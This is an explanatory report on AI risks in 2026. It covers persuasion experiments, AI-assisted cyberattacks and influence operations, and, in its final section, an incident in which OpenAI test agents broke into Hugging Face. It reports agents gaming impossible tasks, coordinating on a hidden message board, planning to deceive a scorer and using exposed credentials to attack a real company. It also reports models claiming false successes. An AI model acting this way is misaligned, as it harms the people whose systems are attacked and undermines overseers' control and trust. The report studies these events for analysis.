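| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher, if later training is the same |
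| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | 12.5 points lower |
| Open-weight models: choosing the reply most likely to persuade | +2.3 | 2.2 points lower |
| Open-weight models: training on past persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | 4.9 points higher |
| Information about the listener | +0.4 | Not reported |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | 10 to 16 points lower in the most persuasive models |

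The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them came from later training. That difference was larger than the gain the researchers predicted from using a hundred times as much computing power. A developer could therefore make a model much more persuasive without making it bigger, and possibly without intending to.

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about six points to nine, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

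Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that groups with little computing power could build highly persuasive AI. That is plausible, but the model that scored the replies was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI controls. A group that wanted to avoid OpenAI's safeguards would need another scoring model and thousands of conversations, with each listener's opinion measured before and after. AISI doesn't share most transcripts from its later persuasion experiments, partly because someone could use them for this kind of training.

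Personal tailoring mattered surprisingly little. The models received people's initial opinions and the reasons for them, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics, but no method added more than one point. This is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people by finding the perfect argument for each person. It doesn't rule out that a chatbot could do more with months of private conversations, and it doesn't apply to fraud, where a personal detail can make a false message believable.

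The most effective strategy was to supply a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, were less effective than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

Models that made more claims also made more false ones. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Inaccuracy is more likely a side effect of making many claims. An honest model could therefore be just as persuasive in principle, but a developer who rewards only persuasion isn't training the model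 to be honest. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### Debate champions and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether AI is more persuasive than people who are good at persuasion. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The design was similar to that of the earlier research, except that nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and the control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

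AI moved opinions by about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

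All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

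The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The models won by supplying more information in the time available, not by using a secret psychological technique. A platform could therefore remove AI's lead within a conversation by limiting the length and frequency of messages. But a campaign would still benefit from using AI, because software can hold thousands of conversations at once and there are very few champion debaters to hire.

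Listeners were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied.

In the last experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, but they do not usually work by typing to strangers and might have done better face to face.

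Giving away a small bonus is also a much easier decision than changing one's vote or making a large donation. The experiment shows that AI can influence what people do as well as what they say, but not how far this extends to decisions that matter more to them.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about politics. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

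Even a small effect after so long is surprising for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. It is also unlikely to have lasted if participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a lead of 1.5 points over human persuaders is much less alarming than the immediate results. Fading would matter little to a campaign that reached people in the last days before an election. A campaign to change a country's opinions for years would probably have to keep talking to the same people, and these experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

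### AI swarms and faked agreement

The experiments so far put one AI in conversation with one person. Schroeder and colleagues are more worried about a swarm, a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and pursue a shared goal. These accounts adapt to people's reactions, can work across several platforms and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts often posted the same text repeatedly, which made them easier to detect. Swarm accounts could write differently from one another, join different communities and test thousands of variations of a message.

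Their main worry is that a swarm could make a fringe opinion look popular. People often judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it, which is sensible only if those others made up their minds independently. Suppose that each person is right about a yes-or-no question 60% of the time. If ten people independently give the same answer, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that they are right are

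$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{10} \approx 58 \text{ to } 1$$

If one operator controls all ten accounts, their agreement is worth at most one opinion, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A reader who can't tell that the accounts share an operator will be far too confident.

The swarm argument, which depends on many voices being more convincing than one, is sound within its limits, but most tests of it are indirect. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) used AI agents in place of human readers and found that the agents' vocabulary became more alike because of what their feeds contained. But when exposure was equal, a message from many sources had no reliable advantage. This counts somewhat against the argument, though AI agents may not respond to apparent popularity as people do. The same limitation applies to *IO Factory* (2026), a framework for simulating whole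 influence campaigns and varying their design.

Two experiments with people give the argument some support. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people changed their opinions more when AI agents formed a majority, though this effect was weaker on normative questions. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), mixed groups of people and AI agents had to agree on a description. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they thought were AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group. Neither experiment shows that a swarm could change political opinions on a real platform.

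Field experiments come closer to real conditions. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), accounts presented as people or bots gave symbolic awards to Reddit users. The awards did not make recipients more active, and awards from bots could make them less active when described as random. This suggests that people resist crude manipulation, but the experiment did not test bots that hold conversations.

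From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested persuasion in conversation by running undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the accounts' comments, found that some accounts claimed false identities. Users and moderators objected after the experiment had ended, Reddit banned the accounts, and the original paper disappeared from public view. The episode shows that AI accounts can take part in a real community for months, but it is poor evidence of how many people they persuaded.

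If a swarm's accounts behave too similarly, a platform can detect statistical patterns that independent users would be unlikely to produce, but accounts that behave too differently may no longer create an impression of agreement. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to respond by imitating real grassroots campaigns, and they see detection as a way to make manipulation harder rather than prevent it.

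### The scarcity of attention

The best objection to the fear of mass AI persuasion is that few people want to discuss politics with a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps: a person has to receive a message before deciding whether to accept it. The number of people a campaign persuades is then roughly

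$$N \times r \times e$$

where $N$ is the number who see an invitation to talk, $r$ the share who accept and $e$ the share whom a conversation persuades.

The researchers first measured $e$ in surveys with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A conversation about university fees for undocumented immigrants raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about five points of that increase remained after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher did equally well. In a second survey, a slightly newer model was no more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements.

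They then measured $r$ by advertising on Meta's platforms and offering people \$1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If 5% of such conversations had a lasting effect, reaching 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes. In a district with 500,000 adults, the same method would win about 220 votes.

Better or cheaper AI would not change these figures much. Without the \$1 payment, each conversation cost \$3.68, of which about five cents paid for the AI and the rest for finding someone to talk to.

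Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs \$48 to \$74 with AI and \$100 with video advertisements. This comparison is probably too favourable to AI, because they assumed that real advertisements have only 1% of the effect found in surveys but that real chatbots have the full effect. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the cost of persuading a voter with advertisements to about \$7.

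Newer models are better at the second step. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on two issues and found that they moved opinions more than standard campaign advertisements. But even if a conversation became twice as persuasive, AI would still cost \$24 to \$37 per voter, compared with \$7 for advertisements.

Some researchers who run persuasion experiments accept this objection. Ben Tappin, who worked on both large studies with AISI, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that research has focused too much on how persuasive each message is. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. It also predicts that AI will mainly help groups that previously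 lacked the means to produce propaganda or monitor people.

### Replies to the objection

A covert account can reply to people who are already arguing, as the Zurich accounts did, instead of inviting them to a conversation. The 0.9% response to an advertisement may therefore greatly understate its reach. But a reply in a busy discussion gets far less attention than a 14-minute conversation, and the experiments can't show how much of the effect would remain.

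Some operations succeed without changing public opinion. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms that harass a journalist or politician until the target withdraws from public life. Scarce attention does little to protect the target, because she is likely to notice abuse in her own inbox.

A separate objection is that opposing campaigns may cancel out. If both parties in an election use equally good AI on the same voters, neither gains much. This is reasonable for open contests between rich parties but less convincing for covert operations, because nobody can answer a private conversation they don't know about. Schroeder and colleagues also doubt that well-meaning swarms could balance malicious ones, since outrage spreads more easily than careful argument and honest groups can't pose as other people.

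Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even when both sides have the same AI, its developer gains influence by deciding which positions the model will argue for. The objection that persuaders must first get people's attention is weakest here, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A company or government that controls a popular chatbot therefore doesn't need to buy an audience.

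Outsiders may also be able to reach a chatbot's users by filling the web with material that developers later use to train their models. Schroeder and colleagues cite the "Pravda" network, which has copied pro-Kremlin articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently for this purpose. Such a campaign can work without people visiting its websites, but only if its claims survive the developers' filtering and appear in the chatbot's answers.

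## What attackers have done with AI so far

Most records of real attacks involving AI are threat-intelligence reports, in which a company or agency describes misuse or attacks it has detected. An AI company can read the instructions a suspicious customer gave its model, so it often knows better than the victim what the AI did. But it may not see what then happened to the victim. A security firm or government sees the damaged network and has to infer from the traces whether AI took part.

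The cases that companies publish are rarely typical. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the fullest recent report, describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company has found. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, these accounts had used AI for all 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods. Because Anthropic chose accounts it knew enough about to classify their techniques, the study shows the range of tasks attackers use AI for but not how common each task is.

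### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group tried to break into about 30 large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies around the world, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as well-resourced and professionally coordinated.

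The operators had several copies of Claude Code work together as penetration testers, specialists companies hire to find weaknesses in their networks by attacking them. Some copies coordinated the work and others carried it out. According to a passage reproduced by Christian (2025), in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently, faster than any human could.

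That percentage doesn't show how much each piece of work mattered. Choosing a target may take one decision, while scanning its network may take thousands of requests. The figure is more useful as a rough guide to labour. If the human share of the work fell to 10–20% of what it had been, the same team could run five to ten times as many campaigns, assuming people's share of the operations matched their share of the hours.

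According to the company, Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results, so they saved less labour.

Some outside security experts doubted the claims when they appeared in November 2025. The report left out technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would have let other defenders look for the same campaign. This was a serious weakness, because readers had to trust a company with an interest in making its model sound powerful. Critics also pointed out that the attackers had relied on well-known hacking tools, but this matters less, because an attacker who can hand the work to AI doesn't need new methods. Other organisations have since found AI agents running similar attacks, which makes the basic account more credible but doesn't confirm the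 percentage.

Retellings also exaggerated the damage. Christian quotes a newsletter as saying that the attackers had infiltrated dozens of organisations, but that was the number they had targeted.

### Nine Mexican government agencies

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point Research included the breach among cases in which AI had executed attacks autonomously. The models probed the agencies' systems, exploited flaws, mapped the networks and gained wider permissions. The attacker gave them tasks and left them to work out the steps.

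The breach compromised some 400 million tax, civil registry, vehicle, patient and electoral records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so there must be fewer victims than records. But someone who can match a person's tax, medical and voting records can do more harm than someone who has only one of them.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and had released much better models by the time of the attack. Attackers evidently don't need a model that can take over AISI's hardest simulated network if the real network is weak enough. The attacker also split the work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so neither company could have seen all of it in its own records.

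A skilled intruder might have got into some of these agencies without AI. The size of the theft doesn't show how much AI contributed, because there is no equivalent attack without it for comparison. The attacker relied on the models to plan the steps, which suggests that they gave him skill as well as speed, but doesn't prove it.

### Students, spies and extortionists

Anthropic found a much wider range of attackers in the cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, GTG-10007, targeted about 50 organisations in education, retail, energy, health, finance and government. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, and one operator was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company.

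The group had a lead agent divide each job among many agents, which worked in parallel. Saved files held target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions, so the agents could resume a campaign where they had stopped. The group copied students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic says the group's hands-on intrusions hit only victims in China, so the foreign records presumably came from its automated work.

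The group's search for unknown software flaws may matter more than these thefts. Its agents took apart the software of network appliances, suggested where flaws might be, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies of the product. They repeated this until an attack worked. One such process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Lee describes these as discovered vulnerabilities, a stronger claim than Anthropic's. The group did confirm several unknown flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory.

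Anthropic calls this an espionage operation, and the material it collected matched a state's interests. But students could have been working for a government, hoping to impress one, or building a portfolio for employers. In any of these cases, a small group was running the kind of research programme that used to require many skilled people.

GTG-20006, an established espionage group that Anthropic links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malicious software. If a product did, the agents rewrote the software until it escaped detection. New detection rules normally slow attackers down because they have to rebuild their tools by hand. Anthropic says that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, rebuild their tools faster than defenders can write new rules.

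Criminals have used AI to attack faster and reach more targets. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched the code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there by mistake. Another broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

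A French-speaking activist working alone, GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. From a campaign-management platform he took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and he built a service that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. He paid nothing for the AI because he used stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the customer's expense.

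People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step, so the AI's autonomy is a poor measure of the harm.

### ARTEX

In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) describes how an operator gives the program a target and a goal, and it divides the work among AI agents that use ordinary hacking tools and choose each step based on the results of the last. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the operator selects. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of misuse, but copies remained available. By late November, the security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI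 Offensive Framework* (2026).

The FBI warned in a 13 November notice that attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing framework, since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that in some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX was particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. It produced a lot of traffic that could trigger alarms, but its speed left defenders little time to respond.

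Some campaigns have figures for both targets and victims. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) gives these figures for the two ARTEX campaigns.

| Campaign | Targets | Confirmed victims |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | About 30 organisations | A small number |
| GTG-50029, activist with Claude, 2026 | 42 organisations | At least 14 |
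| Vapor Panda, Chinese espionage group with ARTEX, 2026 | More than 200 organisations | At least 9 |
| Storm-0940, China-aligned group with ARTEX, 2026 | More than 2,250 customers of the software company ConnectWise | At least 162 |

The confirmed success rates of the ARTEX campaigns are only about 4% and 7%, though the true rates may be higher because some victims don't know they were breached. But a low rate is enough when attempts are cheap. Check Point found ARTEX agents running large-scale attacks with little human input for a few hundred dollars, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). If a campaign like Vapor Panda's cost \$500, each confirmed victim would have cost about \$56. This estimate is only illustrative because it combines figures from different campaigns, and it excludes the operators' wages.

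Check Point also found that the agents often failed and sometimes reported successes that had not happened. Claude had also reported false successes a year earlier. These reports waste attackers' time but don't protect their other targets.

South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. A gang stole about 8.2 million records in the attacks, mostly with ARTEX. Arrests could eventually produce better evidence than threat-intelligence reports, because investigators can examine suspects' computers and ask the suspects what they could have done without AI.

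### Attacks on governments in late 2026

The European Commission, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions and the Canadian government each reported an AI-assisted attack in November 2026. Their statements are much less detailed than the AI companies' reports.

| Victim | What officials said about AI | What officials said about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | It was an "AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool | Several applications offline; no evidence by 19 November of a data breach affecting staff as a whole |
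| UK Department for Work and Pensions | AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack | Some services offline; no evidence of customer data loss; benefits and pensions still paid |
| Canadian government | The activity appeared to come from attackers using AI-enabled tools | A breach of the system for export permits, which was back in service by 28 November |

The Commission detected the attack on its systems on 22 October but confirmed it publicly only on 19 November, after the news site Politico reported it. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reports that spokesman Thomas Regnier did not name the tool or the attackers and knew of no ransom demand. Politico identified the tool as ARTEX. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) says the affected systems reportedly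 included one that staff use for payslips and another for medical reimbursements.

Regnier's phrase "AI generated" suggests that AI ran the whole attack, but he also made the weaker claim that people can misuse AI tools to detect vulnerabilities. According to the Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026), this was the first cyberattack with an AI tool that the EU had reported. The attackers may plausibly have used ARTEX, because CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, had warned about the tool two weeks earlier and had seen similar activity against EU bodies. If they did use it, agents probably did much of the scanning and chose many of the steps, though the Commission has not said so.

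The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) first described the cyberattack on it as "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems" (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Two days later, on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) notes that the government has not identified the tools or methods and that its assessment is not a finished forensic finding. Burnham may be right, but he used the attack to argue for international safeguards, which is a reason to wait for the investigation.

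Canada's announcement came the same day. Officials had noticed unauthorised activity in government networks over several weeks, which led them to discover the export-permit breach on 25 November. They said that, in general, AI helps attackers find and use known weaknesses faster, but they did not explain what AI had done in this case. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) adds that officials didn't name the attackers, say whether anyone had stolen information, or link the activity to the attacks in Europe.

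Other governments had trouble in the same weeks. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) lists Italian and Swiss warnings about autonomous AI attacks on critical infrastructure, and incidents at an American financial agency and a Czech digital agency. It doesn't mention AI playing a role in either incident. The evidence falls well short of showing that every government breach that autumn was part of one AI campaign.

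### Whether AI's role is still secondary

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a table of recent trends in cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had sped up attackers' existing methods, but that other causes probably explained more of the change. Their evidence ended in December 2025, so it included GTG-1002 but none of the ARTEX attacks.

The judgment about existing methods has held up well. IBTimes UK reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC said that attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, but that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and AI gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. Microsoft similarly found no new techniques in ARTEX.

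AI-assisted discovery of unknown flaws is a partial exception. Anthropic says none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique, but the activist GTG-50029 used an exploit he developed with Claude to break into at least four websites through an undocumented flaw. Google has disrupted the first campaign that used an AI-developed zero-day exploit, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. Attackers have long exploited unknown flaws, but cheaper discovery would make this possible for attackers who could never have afforded it.

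AI's contribution to these trends is harder to judge, because an attack that used AI might have happened without it. For example, attacks might rise from 1,000 to 1,300 in a year, with 400 of the 1,300 using AI. If 250 of those 400 would have happened anyway, AI caused 150 attacks, or half the increase. If all 400 would have happened anyway, AI caused none of the increase. Threat-intelligence reports can help count the attacks that used AI, but they rarely show what the attackers would have done without it.

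ARTEX appeared in July, attackers were using it by August, and AI-assisted attacks rose sharply from September. This timing suggests that AI was probably a main cause of the late-2026 increase in automated attacks on systems exposed to the internet, and calling it a "secondary" cause now seems to understate its role. There is no comparable evidence for cybercrime as a whole, which includes many frauds and thefts that need no break-in. To measure AI's role better, governments would need to publish the total number of attacks alongside the number that involved AI.

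### Influence operations and their audiences

AI companies may see an influence operation while its operators are still planning it and writing the material, but they lose sight of it after publication. Anthropic therefore uses public sources and other companies' data to estimate an operation's reach, and rates that reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One covers content confined to one community on one platform, and higher categories indicate wider public exposure.

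The campaigns in two of Anthropic's nine recent cases spread differently. In one, an operation that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real news with a political slant, sometimes in opposite directions for different audiences. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and more than 300 fake accounts on X promoted them. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified got little visible response, and Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two.

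Anthropic says it stopped this campaign before it could build a real audience. That may be so, but the campaign probably had several months to attract readers, because the operators registered their sites in mid-2025 and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards. Its failure to build a real audience fits the view that the main constraint on propaganda is attention, which AI can't manufacture.

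The other operation reached Category Four. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare pro-Russian and anti-French material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner mercenary group created in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. AI made the operation cheaper to run, but its audience came from the station, which broadcast the material every day. Telegram channels and local news outlets spread the material further. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required political loyalty, and helped to score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. It refused to name real people as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

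OpenAI had found a similar pattern in May 2024, when it reported on five influence operations that had used its models and rated none above Category Two. The Breakout Scale measures exposure, so a Category Four campaign may still change few minds. An operation in a low category can also do serious harm. In another of Anthropic's cases, someone copied a real activist's account and held live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. Deceiving a few people who risk arrest may do more damage than publishing thousands of unread articles.

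### Weapons and biological research

The biological cases in Anthropic's September report involve researchers, not novices. Lee reports that the researchers used Claude for questionable work on making one virus spread more easily and escape immunity, and on adapting a dangerous bird flu to mammals. Some tried to get around Claude's safeguards or hide the work's purpose.

Scientists sometimes study how a virus might become more dangerous to prepare for it, so these requests don't prove that anyone wanted a weapon. Hiding the purpose is more suspicious, though a researcher might hide it because a filter keeps blocking legitimate work. The cases are most useful as evidence that people with scientific training, whom the large laboratory trial left out, seek this kind of help. The reported requests don't show how much Claude helped these people.

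According to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to help write and test software for a guided rocket and to work on a planned ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 km. Anthropic blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and had no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. A user in China developed software for suppressing air defences and changed a simulation to include 12 targets in Taiwan. Developers, probably Russian freelancers, worked on an autonomous swarm of attack drones.

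In several of these cases, people who already had a weapons project used Claude for ordinary engineering help. As with phishing emails, safeguards that check requests one at a time will miss some of this work. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report and opposed smears against the country.

### What the records miss

Each AI company sees only its own users, and attackers can use models that no company monitors. The FBI examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they were cheap and capable, and had no obvious safeguards against requests framed as penetration testing. American AI companies would therefore have missed most of this activity. DeepSeek could see requests sent through its own service, but not requests to copies of its models that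 attackers run themselves.

Such attacks still leave traces in the victim's network, and attackers sometimes leave their own systems exposed by mistake. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 computers with an exposed ARTEX control panel, though about 650 of them appeared to be copies in two blocks of identical machines. A similar count by Check Point found 1,608, and its researchers got into the databases of ten badly configured installations. Such databases can show what an agent did, even when the model's developer can't monitor its use. But the ten belonged to careless operators, who may be less skilled than the rest. An exposed panel alone also doesn't prove an attack, because security teams use ARTEX legitimately.

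AI also makes it harder to identify attackers. Investigators used to take sophisticated tools as a sign of a state attacker, but Anthropic considers this unreliable now that individuals can build similar tools with AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft found both Chinese and North Korean state groups using the same software, ARTEX, and criminals use it too, so finding it in a network does little to identify the attacker. An attacker who uses a stolen API key may also appear in an AI company's records as a legitimate customer.

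Given these gaps, there is probably more misuse than the published record shows, and the average case is probably less dramatic than the published ones. The record also lags behind what the best models can do. In the cases Anthropic reported, the only misuse it found of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, was one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The other attackers used weaker models, perhaps because stronger safeguards kept them from using the best ones.

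## Incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Most of the known cases happened during tests of hacking ability, in which evaluators had switched off safeguards and given the agents a different target.

An unauthorised action by an AI agent can have several causes at once. The test may be faulty, for instance because it sets an impossible task or leaves a route to the internet open. The agent may pursue its assigned goal by means that nobody allowed, or it may pursue a goal of its own. The last cause would be the most worrying, because the goal could remain after evaluators repaired the test and rewrote the instructions.

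### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden "flag". From 7 July the company launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

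Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the models wrote before they acted.

ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July, one of them found that it could leave notes for other agents on a server they all used to install software. Another agent found the notes and wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

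Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they divided up the work of deceiving the scorer. One agent with a large remaining budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents could pause or veto one another's plans, and some began signing their messages cryptographically because anyone could post under any name.

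On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, that might reveal how the scorer worked. By the next afternoon about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

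Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July and began containing it the next day.

### What drove the attack

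The test was faulty. It set impossible tasks, and the shared server gave the agents a way to communicate and a way to reach the internet. The agents broke into a company to learn how to get around a check of their transcripts, which they wrongly believed was part of the scoring. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first night.

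Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warnings. The company's own timeline begins on 8 May, when an agent in training could not reach the files it needed for its task and tried to break through the same server. By the end of May, agents had built an earlier message board there and used it to help one another reach the internet. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic made the server unavailable, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the server and resumed its tests on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day. OpenAI had trained the main model while the first board existed, so the model may have learned to look for one.

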